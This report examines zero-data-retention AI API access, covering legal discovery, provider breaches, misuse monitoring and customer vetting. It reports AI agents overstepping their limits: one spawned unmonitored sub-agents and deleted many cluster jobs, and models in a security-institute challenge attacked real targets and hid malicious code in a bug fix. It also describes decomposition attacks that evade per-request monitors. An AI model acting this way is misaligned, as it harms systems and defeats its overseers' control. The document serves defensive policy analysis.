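This is weaker evidence of danger to businesses than it seems from the numbers. The logs were anonymised, and eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* describes the first sample as consumer chats. Neither handover is evidence of a court giving a company's API traffic to its opponents. But a merger plan would be much harder to anonymise than a request for a recipe, because the facts that identify the companies are often the secret itself.

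In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs. In August OpenAI denied violating a preservation order, Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

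The extra 30 days can matter even though courts can already reach the hospital's own files, where the same letters may sit for decades. When someone demands those files, the hospital receives the demand and can object to it. In their lawsuit about newspaper articles, the publishers directed their demand at OpenAI, so its customers had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them, which it did unsuccessfully.

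### Theft from the provider

A stored copy can also be stolen. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz alerted the company. The case shows that chat logs can be exposed by accident, though it doesn't establish that criminals took anything or indicate how secure Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems are.

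An employee with access to the provider's logs could misuse them without having to break in. A bank may worry about this more than a software company does, because a single line about an unannounced takeover is easy to remember and can be worth a lot of money to a dishonest reader.

ZDR doesn't remove these risks completely. An intruder who controlled the provider's live systems could still read requests as they passed through. Without a log, though, the intruder would have to stay in the system to collect requests and couldn't copy a month of past work at once.

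### What Anthropic's controls answer

Anthropic responds that few people can open the retained text, that it logs every access, and that it normally deletes the text after 30 days. It also lets eligible organisations view access records and manage their own encryption keys.

The access records let customers check Anthropic's promise about staff access to their data. When a customer has the feature enabled, an entry appears in its activity feed each time an Anthropic employee views its retained data. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* limits this viewing to safety reviews and incident response. The feature covers prompts and responses sent through Anthropic's main API for messages or through Claude Code. A bank could feed the entries into its security software and ask questions the same day.

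Anthropic also writes these entries to a signed, append-only log, which is still in beta. It calls the entries "tamper-evident", a weaker claim than the "tamper-proof" in its help article. Someone might still try to alter an entry, but the customer could detect the change without having to trust the systems that run Claude.

Together, these measures address the fear of curious staff well. An employee who wanted to browse a bank's prompts would need approval and a reason, and would leave a record that the bank could see. The measures help less when the reviewer has a legitimate reason to look. If a classifier wrongly flags the takeover prompt and an approved reviewer opens it, the log records the access as designed, but the bank learns only afterwards that an outsider has seen the price and now holds inside information.

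Automatic deletion limits the damage from a theft. At 500 letters a day, a thief could take about 15,000 of the hospital's letters if the provider deletes them after 30 days, compared with more than 180,000 if it keeps them for a year. The patients whose letters are still stored would remain exposed. A preservation order can also suspend deletion, so the provider might hold the most letters when a lawsuit has drawn attention to them.

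With a customer-managed key, the provider encrypts stored text under a key that the customer controls and can withdraw. This helps if someone steals the storage without the key, but it helps less if an intruder takes over systems that are authorised to use the key. Anthropic's monitoring software must be able to use the key, because it can't search encrypted text for signs of an attack. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between keeping employees out and keeping the company's systems out.

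Customers should also ask what happens to text that Anthropic needs to preserve. The documentation on access records mentions a "preservation record", which automated processing can create for content under customer-managed keys. A bank that counts on withdrawing its key as a last resort would want to know whether preserved content would still be readable after it did so.

None of these controls defeats a court order. If Anthropic's systems can read the text, a judge can order Anthropic to use them, and a customer that withdrew its key to frustrate the order could face legal trouble itself. Forrester raised a related fear that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become linked, noting that the 30-day window matched one in a White House executive order. That order concerned companies sharing new models with the government before release, so the match is poor evidence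 that officials will see customers' prompts. Enterprises have reason enough to worry without it, because investigators can seek a stored record with a warrant or subpoena, whatever the reason for storing it.

The controls also can't help when storing the text is itself a breach of the customer's obligations. The maker of the letter-writing tool has promised forty clinics that nobody else will keep a copy, so even a well-guarded copy breaks that promise. The law firm under a protective order has the same problem. The toolmaker can ask the clinics for permission, and the law firm can ask the judge. Either can instead use an older model that still comes with ZDR, or keep those documents away from the model altogether. Customer-held logging might satisfy the clinics, since the monitoring copy would stay with the toolmaker. The law firm would still have to ask the judge whether the provider's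 software may read the copy the firm holds.

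## What misuse goes unnoticed when nothing is kept?

The safety case for keeping records is that some misuse is visible only across several requests. Researchers have measured how much detection improves when a detector can see earlier requests, and Anthropic has published detailed accounts of spies and criminals it caught misusing Claude. There is much less evidence about what zero-data-retention customers do.

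### Harm that one exchange doesn't show

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters in August 2026. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A system administrator might routinely ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

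The later questions could also come from the company's own security team. OpenAI argues that broader context helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse, so a history can also clear an honest customer. If the earlier conversations were about a test the company had ordered on its own systems, the later questions would look much less alarming.

Researchers call the deliberate version a decomposition attack. The attacker splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless, has the model do them separately, and combines the answers elsewhere. A classifier that checks each request on its own can judge every part correctly, and the provider can still end up helping with the harmful task.

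Repeated probing is a cruder approach, in which someone may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a failed request in the hope that one works. A classifier with no history treats the three-hundredth attempt like the first, though the probing would be obvious from the full list. Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts, so that even the complete history of any one account looks innocent. The provider then has to work out which accounts belong together before it can compare their requests.

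An agent can cause harm without anyone intending it. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Deleting a file is normal for a coding agent, but whether a particular deletion was allowed may depend on an instruction given hours earlier.

Under ZDR, a per-request classifier can usually still read the earlier messages in a conversation, because the model doesn't remember them and the customer's software normally sends them again with each new message. But the classifier can't read the customer's other conversations, or those of other accounts. If an agent hands part of its job to a second agent, the second agent's requests may not include the original instructions.

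### How much a history helps

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) compares two kinds of monitor on simulated traffic in which attackers spread cyberattacks over many conversations. The standard monitor judged conversations separately, while the "stateful" one could also draw on earlier conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the standard monitor caught 75.0% of attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.72% of harmless conversations. The stateful monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of campaigns, depending on its settings, and wrongly flagged 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. Access to earlier conversations therefore reduced the share of missed campaigns from 25.0% to between 12.8% and 18.9%.

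Attacks are probably much rarer than that in real traffic, so the researchers also tested a mix of a hundred harmless conversations for every attack conversation. The stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and wrongly flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor would have had to wrongly flag 9.01% to catch as many campaigns. For a customer with 500 harmless conversations a day, the stateful monitor would raise about 22 false alarms a day and the standard monitor about 45. Either number would be hard to manage if a person had to check each alarm.

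*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested nine AI models as monitors, showing them either one message at a time or all the messages so far. On tasks split into smaller steps, all nine had a higher AUC when they saw all the messages so far. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

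The gains ranged from 0.033 to 0.089. These look small because the monitors already scored well without a history. Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released model from Meta, scored 0.904 on single messages and 0.968 on sequences, so the history removed about two-thirds of its ranking errors. The test used synthetic data, and its harmful requests came from the same collection that earlier researchers had used to find this effect. The test is therefore better evidence that history helps than of how much it would help a real provider.

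Keeping a history of requests doesn't guarantee that misuse will be noticed. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) presents an early monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests across independent conversations, but decomposition attacks could still often get past it. Detection is harder still when attackers use identities that nobody can link. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defensive policies, and all of them either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

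A provider could keep every word for 30 days and still miss a campaign spread across several accounts if it couldn't tell that they belonged to the same person. Identity checks might make it harder for one person to open several accounts, which is one reason to consider vetting alongside logging.

### What gave real operations away

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks that seemed legitimate in isolation. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

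The "sustained nature of the attack" eventually led to the attackers' detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Zero data retention would probably have hidden the extent of this operation more than its existence. The group sent thousands of requests at its peak, at several operations per second, and a provider can count requests without storing their text. Anthropic might also have kept the sessions that classifiers flagged, but it would have lost the earlier, unflagged requests, and possibly the names of some targets with them. It might then have banned the accounts without knowing everyone it needed to warn.

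A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a few dozen more operations, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A cell in northern Yemen ran one of them, using Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket and two missile programmes. Its members split the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the cell still test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why.

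Anthropic found the cell through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. Under zero data retention, it could have blocked the same requests but would have struggled to see that the others were part of a missile programme.

The table shows how Anthropic found some of the others. The last column is a judgment about what ZDR would have hidden, because Anthropic doesn't say that any of these accounts had ZDR.

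| Operation | What revealed it | What ZDR would have hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian buyer sourced military and dual-use goods through other countries | Not stated | The pattern across ordinary-looking quotes and tenders, though his briefings openly described evading trade controls |
| One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to write fake political news | Internal investigation | The matching text from different accounts |
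| Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning | Not stated for this case; Anthropic says it uses metadata to find such networks | Evidence of the purpose, more than the network itself |
| A Russian-run operation wrote propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from researchers | The earlier scripts and contracts |
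| A Kenyan account wrote political posts in batches of 50 | A tip from OpenAI | The earlier batches |
| A Chinese studio ran over 20 dating apps with AI characters posing as people | Not stated; Anthropic says account-abuse checks often disrupt such networks | Fairly little, because the conversations looked like ordinary role-play |

Anyone can report a suspicious ZDR customer too, but the provider has no earlier text to confirm the tip. The case of the Russian buyer is more encouraging for per-request classifiers. Most of his requests were mundane, but a classifier trained to detect sanctions evasion could have caught one of his briefings even if he had sent nothing else that day.

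Better logs might not have helped much in the dating-app case. More than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and the studio advertised its service as fully human. Anthropic says the deception and the way the studio made money weren't visible in any exchange. Someone had to look at the apps to find them.

Only one case study in the report mentions zero data retention (ZDR). In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research involved altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a ZDR service to hide its content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's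 users kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR.

This is good evidence that people evading a provider's rules see ZDR as useful cover, but weaker evidence that ZDR defeated the safeguards. A per-request classifier started the investigation, and Anthropic had evidence that it blocked every exchange associated with the original requests. The platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside the ZDR channel, which probably gave Anthropic much of what it knows about them. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

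Stored text also let Anthropic search for cases that no alarm had flagged. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

### What classifiers stop without a history

Per-request classifiers and the model's own refusals stop a lot of misuse. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building spyware, although the safeguards worked less consistently when he divided up the work. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic thinks the help he got was mostly clerical.

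Stronger safeguards can also lead attackers to switch models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

Some illegal material can be identified without context. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material after matching uploads against known files. A classifier that recognises new material led to another 2,018 reports. Zero data retention makes little difference here because flagged images are an exception to it.

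But classifiers can fail, and a provider that hasn't stored the text can't go back and check what they missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of an Anthropic document, describes such a failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology were turned off for about 133 million exchanges between Anthropic's models and contractors who rate the models' answers. The same setting also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

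Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could later use a newer model to review them. That model flagged 62 transcripts that weren't part of authorised safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If the same fault had affected zero-data-retention customers, Anthropic would have had to guess whether any misuse had occurred.

However, keeping text doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice misuse quickly. A French-speaking activist used stolen API keys to attack European political organisations for a month, and the bird-flu researcher worked for weeks. The reports don't show how long either would have continued under ZDR, so we can't tell how much time retention saved.

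It is also hard to say how much misuse can be detected only from a retained history. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, while its threat reports cover the most notable and novel operations it found, which are likely to be more elaborate than average. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, the models for which Anthropic requires retention. The reason could be the retention rule, the stronger classifiers or the fact that Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

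There is almost no published evidence about ZDR accounts in particular. The threat reports don't show how many of the banned accounts had ZDR or how often ZDR customers broke the rules. ZDR customers may be unusually honest, since most have to get past a sales team, or their misuse may go unseen. Anthropic also published its strongest evidence after it began requiring retention, so it had a reason to emphasise cases where retained history mattered.

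Providers could reduce this uncertainty without storing anyone's prompts. Their classifiers run on both ZDR and ordinary traffic, so they could publish how often each group triggers the classifiers. These rates wouldn't reveal carefully disguised attacks, but they would show whether people who openly misuse the models are more or less common among ZDR customers.

### Five test cases

A ZDR policy should be judged against specific kinds of misuse, because a safeguard that stops one may do nothing about another. The five cases below all involve ZDR access to a highly capable model and requests that look harmless individually. Misuse that is recognizable from a single request is left out because a per-request classifier has a fair chance of stopping it.

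A **front company** is a business that hides who is behind it or what it wants the model for. Suppose a criminal group registers a small consultancy that claims to test clients' software for weaknesses. It pays its bills and gets approved for ZDR, then uses the model to prepare attacks on companies that never hired it. Anthropic has described a real case of a similar disguise, though not one involving such attacks. It says MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself and used it to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes the aim was to collect the exchanges and train MiniMax's own models on them.

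**Stolen credentials** let an attacker misuse an honest customer's account. A thief with the hospital's API key could run attacks while the discharge letters continue as usual. A log of content would make the sudden change from medical letters to network scans obvious. The activist who targeted political organisations used stolen keys, hid his traffic among that of their real owners, and got inside at least 14 of his 42 targets. Another criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks made with compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests.

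A **malicious employee** already has permission to use the account, so she doesn't need a stolen key. An analyst at the bank might use the model during working hours to prepare a theft from one of its clients, mixing those requests with her normal work. The requests would come from the bank's usual network. There is little public evidence about this kind of misuse. The closest example involves contractors at Anthropic's suppliers rather than a customer's staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 through an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks.

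An AI agent can **exceed its authority** even when its user is honest and the account is valid. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started others, which also weren't monitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered this from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

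The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets on the internet. One tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to make the change look approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was running without its normal safeguards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers, so customers would be less likely to see this behaviour. But the malicious bug fix shows how an agent could do serious harm through steps that programmers take every day, such as opening an account or submitting a fix.

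Suppose the toolmaker has ZDR and one of the forty "clinics" using its letter-writing tool is really an **unknown downstream user** trying to obtain prescription drugs with forged letters. The toolmaker is honest, and its application to the provider was truthful. Anthropic found a much less innocent intermediary when it investigated research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A reseller was passing requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, so Anthropic saw a single account holder throughout. Together, the customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them had it draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

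## What can customer vetting establish, and what does it miss?

Proposals for vetting AI customers usually borrow know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banks, which have dealt with front companies and false identities for decades. These checks can establish that a company exists, who owns it and whether it is under government sanctions. They reveal much less about what the company's staff, or someone who steals its password, will later do with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic already run similar checks on customers who want help with sensitive security work, though neither company designed them to decide who gets zero-data-retention access.

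### From bank accounts to model access

Suppose the criminal group behind the fake security consultancy wants a bank account. The bank first compares the company's legal name, address and registration number with official records, and asks the person opening the account for a passport or similar document. An AI provider can run the same identity checks.

The bank then asks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, even through other companies. American rules generally require banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it. An AI provider could catch a shell company like MiniMax's this way. But criminals could name a nominee, someone with a clean record who poses as the owner for a fee.

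The bank then does sanctions screening, comparing the names with government lists of people and companies it may not deal with. This check is quick, and AI companies can easily copy it. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI had already introduced it with the identity-checking company Persona before it began asking some API customers for ID in 2025. The screening only catches people a government has already listed.

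The bank also asks what the company does, how much money it expects to move, and where. An AI provider would ask what the customer wants the model for and who will use it. It might ask a security firm who authorises the firm's tests.

Finally, the bank keeps reviewing the customer by updating the file when the owners change and monitoring payments. If the consultancy claimed ten local clients and then receives forty transfers from strangers abroad, the bank can ask why and report it. International standards call for banks to keep transaction records for at least five years.

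ZDR removes most of the AI equivalent of that last step. The provider can still recheck the owners every year, but it can't compare last month's requests with the work described in the application. Asking about purpose is useful to a bank in large part because the bank can test the answer later.

### Who has proposed it

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an early proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, would have the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. Export controls on chips did not stop foreign developers from renting the same chips remotely. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud company can also cut off a customer at any time. The scheme was aimed at people who build models. Misusing a finished model through an API takes far less computing power,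 so someone doing that would probably fall below the threshold. The scheme also doesn't address how long a model provider should keep prompts.

More recently, Geoffrey Mattson, the head of the identity-security company SecureAuth, predicted that providers of very powerful models will have to certify that they know "the intention of the customer is good" (quoted in Willing, 2026, *Fable 5's Double Exposure*). This is more than banks promise. They check who a customer is and report suspicious behaviour, but no document proves good intentions. Mattson's company also stands to gain if providers need better identity checks. He also wants real-time monitoring, because an AI agent can start other agents and there is no standard way to trace who is responsible for them. Willing treats Anthropic's 30-day retention as a separate worry, and Mattson doesn't say whether vetted customers should be exempt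 from it.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends combining vetting with content logging, but for the foreign employees of American AI companies rather than their customers. The checks would grow stricter with access. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also have their foreign contacts reviewed, and the few who could copy a model or disable its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. Companies would log employees' prompts and the models' responses. A log of opened files may be enough in other industries, but a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file. The article doesn't specify how long companies should keep the logs.

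AI companies could easily extend the graduated checks from employees to customers. Extending the logging would be harder, because a company can record its employees' work without breaking a promise, while zero-data-retention customers have negotiated terms that prevent such records.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak is OpenAI's set of security products. Approved customers can also get models that refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI introduced two levels of access in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue is mainly for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research.

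An impostor who gets Red access gains far more than one who gets Blue access. OpenAI tested how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as combining several weaknesses into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, complied with 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers reach through Red access, complied with 95.0%.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the check for companies. The applicant fills in a form, and Persona then emails the applicant's contact to complete a "Know Your Business" verification, the corporate version of KYC. OpenAI separately reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable. It may ask about the organisation, its security skills and its planned defensive work, and it considers the risk and how much the applicant could contribute to wider security. These criteria focus on risk,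 whereas the published rules for ordinary ZDR are mostly commercial. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, the looser settings stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular users or projects.

Customers may use Daybreak access only for their own internal security work. They can't resell it, build it into a product or pass other people's requests through it. OpenAI refers companies with outward-facing work to a separate partner programme.

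Approval doesn't include ZDR either. A company has to request ZDR separately for the exact organisation and endpoint it will use, so a bank could pass the Daybreak check and still have its security team's prompts logged.

GPT-6 Cyber has tighter rules than GPT-5.6 Cyber, which every Red customer can use. Customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses they have registered. OpenAI also says that projects with ZDR "generally" require Private Safety Processing, its automated monitoring of patterns across requests. That wording allows exceptions, but OpenAI tells customers to check that they have set up Private Safety Processing if their requests fail.

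OpenAI had similarly said that an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, might come with extra limits for "no-visibility" uses such as ZDR, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. So OpenAI usually wants some way to see patterns in use, even for customers it has identified and investigated. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes its customer checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and the company relies on other safeguards as well.

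### Anthropic's Mythos programme

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 under Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software. The partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the company then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

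Organisations can now apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the newest version to security teams and life scientists who pass one of its verification programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for security work:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
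| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration details. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants proof that the team already does red teaming. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certifier's website, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

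In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* listed ZDR customers as ineligible for the programme, but by July Anthropic was letting them join through a separate workspace with retention turned on. Customers exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can now use all the programme's models under ZDR, but only for internal work. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited the interim arrangement to eligible programme customers who already had ZDR. These customers are the closest real example of vetting without a stored record of content, though Anthropic intends to move them to monitoring in their own storage.

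### The order to exclude foreign nationals

On Friday, 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

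The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

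The legal basis was new too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had advised companies in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The dispute took about two weeks to settle. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

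Mattson took the shutdown as evidence that AI companies don't know who uses their models. He is right about individual people, but a KYC check on each business customer would not have solved the problem. The check could show that the hospital is a real American institution with lawful owners, but not the nationality of every nurse whose work passes through its software, because the software sends every request with the hospital's credentials, whoever wrote the letter. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned customers that such rules could apply to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that sends prompts to a restricted model.

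Stored prompts wouldn't have helped much either. Anthropic already required 30-day retention for both models, but a prompt such as a discharge letter rarely reveals the nationality of the person who typed it. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed its customers to check their own users and block the foreign ones, but the order took effect immediately. That month, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could ask Claude users for ID in some circumstances. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* said the change was unlikely to bring Fable 5 back.

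When the government first relaxed the order, it granted the exemption by organisation. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption for Mythos 5 covered foreign employees of both Anthropic and the trusted partners. Officials were evidently willing to let an approved organisation take responsibility for its staff, which is how most business vetting works. The episode is therefore a better argument against rules based on each user's nationality than against vetting companies.

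### How many honest applicants a check turns away

Suppose 10,000 companies apply for zero-data-retention access to a highly capable model and ten of them are malicious. The provider's check catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the others. These rates are invented because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives error rates in its guides.

| | Admitted | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
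| Malicious applicants (10) | 2 | 8 |
| Honest applicants (9,990) | About 9,790 | About 200 |

The check lowers the share of malicious customers from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,900. But about 25 of every 26 companies it turns away are honest. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a provider that shared its list of rejected companies with competitors would mostly harm honest ones.

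A second review would help if the reviewer could tell the groups apart better than the first check did. At two hours for each of the 208 rejected applications, it would take one employee about ten weeks, which a large AI company can afford.

The eight malicious applicants who are rejected can also try again. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its security programme reapply after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, about five of the ten would get in within three tries. In practice a provider would remember the first application and should be more suspicious of the second, but a criminal group can return under another company's name. OpenAI's ordinary organisation check slows this down, because one ID can verify only one organisation in 90 days, according to Biometric Update.

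The 80% is also an average over very different applicants. A careless fraudster with a week-old website is easy to catch, while an intelligence agency can afford a real office and real employees. The two impostors who get through will probably be among the best prepared. If they receive ZDR, the provider is also least likely to notice its mistake.

### The five test cases

Customer vetting works best against a front company. Under Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential has to show that it registered at least a year ago and publishes information about its services. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year, and two testers with security certificates. The fake consultancy would struggle to produce all this honestly. Its owners could buy a dormant company and forge a client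 report, but they would still need certificates that the issuer would confirm, which a state could get by employing qualified testers.

The same check misses a thief who uses stolen credentials, because the account belongs to an honest customer. Two security conditions attached to these programmes help with this, and neither requires the provider to store prompts. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it no longer allows long-lived keys. Under the seven-day limit, the criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have had to steal a new one at least twice. OpenAI's address allowlist would make a stolen GPT-6 Cyber key useless unless the thief could also send requests through the customer's network.

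A company check can verify every fact about the bank without revealing anything about the malicious bank analyst. In its two higher tiers, Anthropic also requires customers to attest that they run background checks, and it limits how many users they can approve. These requirements reduce the number of people who could misuse the access. But a background check would not flag the analyst if she has a clean record, and Anthropic relies on the bank's word that it did the check properly.

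Vetting customers does almost nothing to stop an AI agent from exceeding its authority, which can happen even when everyone involved is honest. Approval could also increase the danger, because approved customers get a model that refuses less. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model pursues something its user doesn't want. It advises customers to run security agents in closed test environments and to turn on an automatic review that can block risky actions.

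Whether vetting would catch the fake clinic using the letter-writing tool is harder to judge, because it depends on whom the provider checks. If the provider checks only the toolmaker, it finds an honest company and misses the clinic. OpenAI's ban on downstream use avoids this problem for Daybreak by excluding both real and fake clinics, but ZDR would make the ban hard to enforce.

Anthropic's security programme allows some outside use, but Anthropic must approve each service separately. A security firm's staff can use Claude for clients who receive only the finished work. Anthropic also accepts products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers, but only if data retention is on. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, which give an unknown user the most control.

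The AI developer could also check downstream users directly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has its customers apply to Anthropic themselves when they want fewer security blocks. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* states that any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic, and that ZDR is off for those requests. If the toolmaker worked this way, the fake clinic would have to show that it was a real medical practice, and so would the 39 honest clinics.

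### Who pays for the checks

The hospital would find a basic check easy because it has public registration, a medical licence and a legal department. If it only wants to summarise letters, the provider doesn't need to know whether its staff hold cybersecurity certifications. Many of the customers with the strongest reasons for wanting ZDR, including banks and law firms, are similarly easy to identify, so checking their identity and ownership would add little to the existing sales process.

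New companies have a harder time qualifying. Three experienced testers who started a business six months ago can't meet Anthropic's one-year registration rule, however good they are. Unless they have one of the other recognised credentials, they can only get Defense Access, which doesn't cover most offensive work. A large competitor can use a security certificate it already holds. The rule makes disposable front companies harder to use, but it also protects established firms from new competitors.

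Independent researchers can apply for the lower tier at both companies but not the higher ones, although they may do the same work as a company's red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses). OpenAI also requires individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys, small devices that prove the right person is signing in. Mundane errors can stop researchers earlier, at OpenAI's ordinary organisation check. OpenAI says common reasons for failing it include a blurry or expired document and a selfie that doesn't match the photo.

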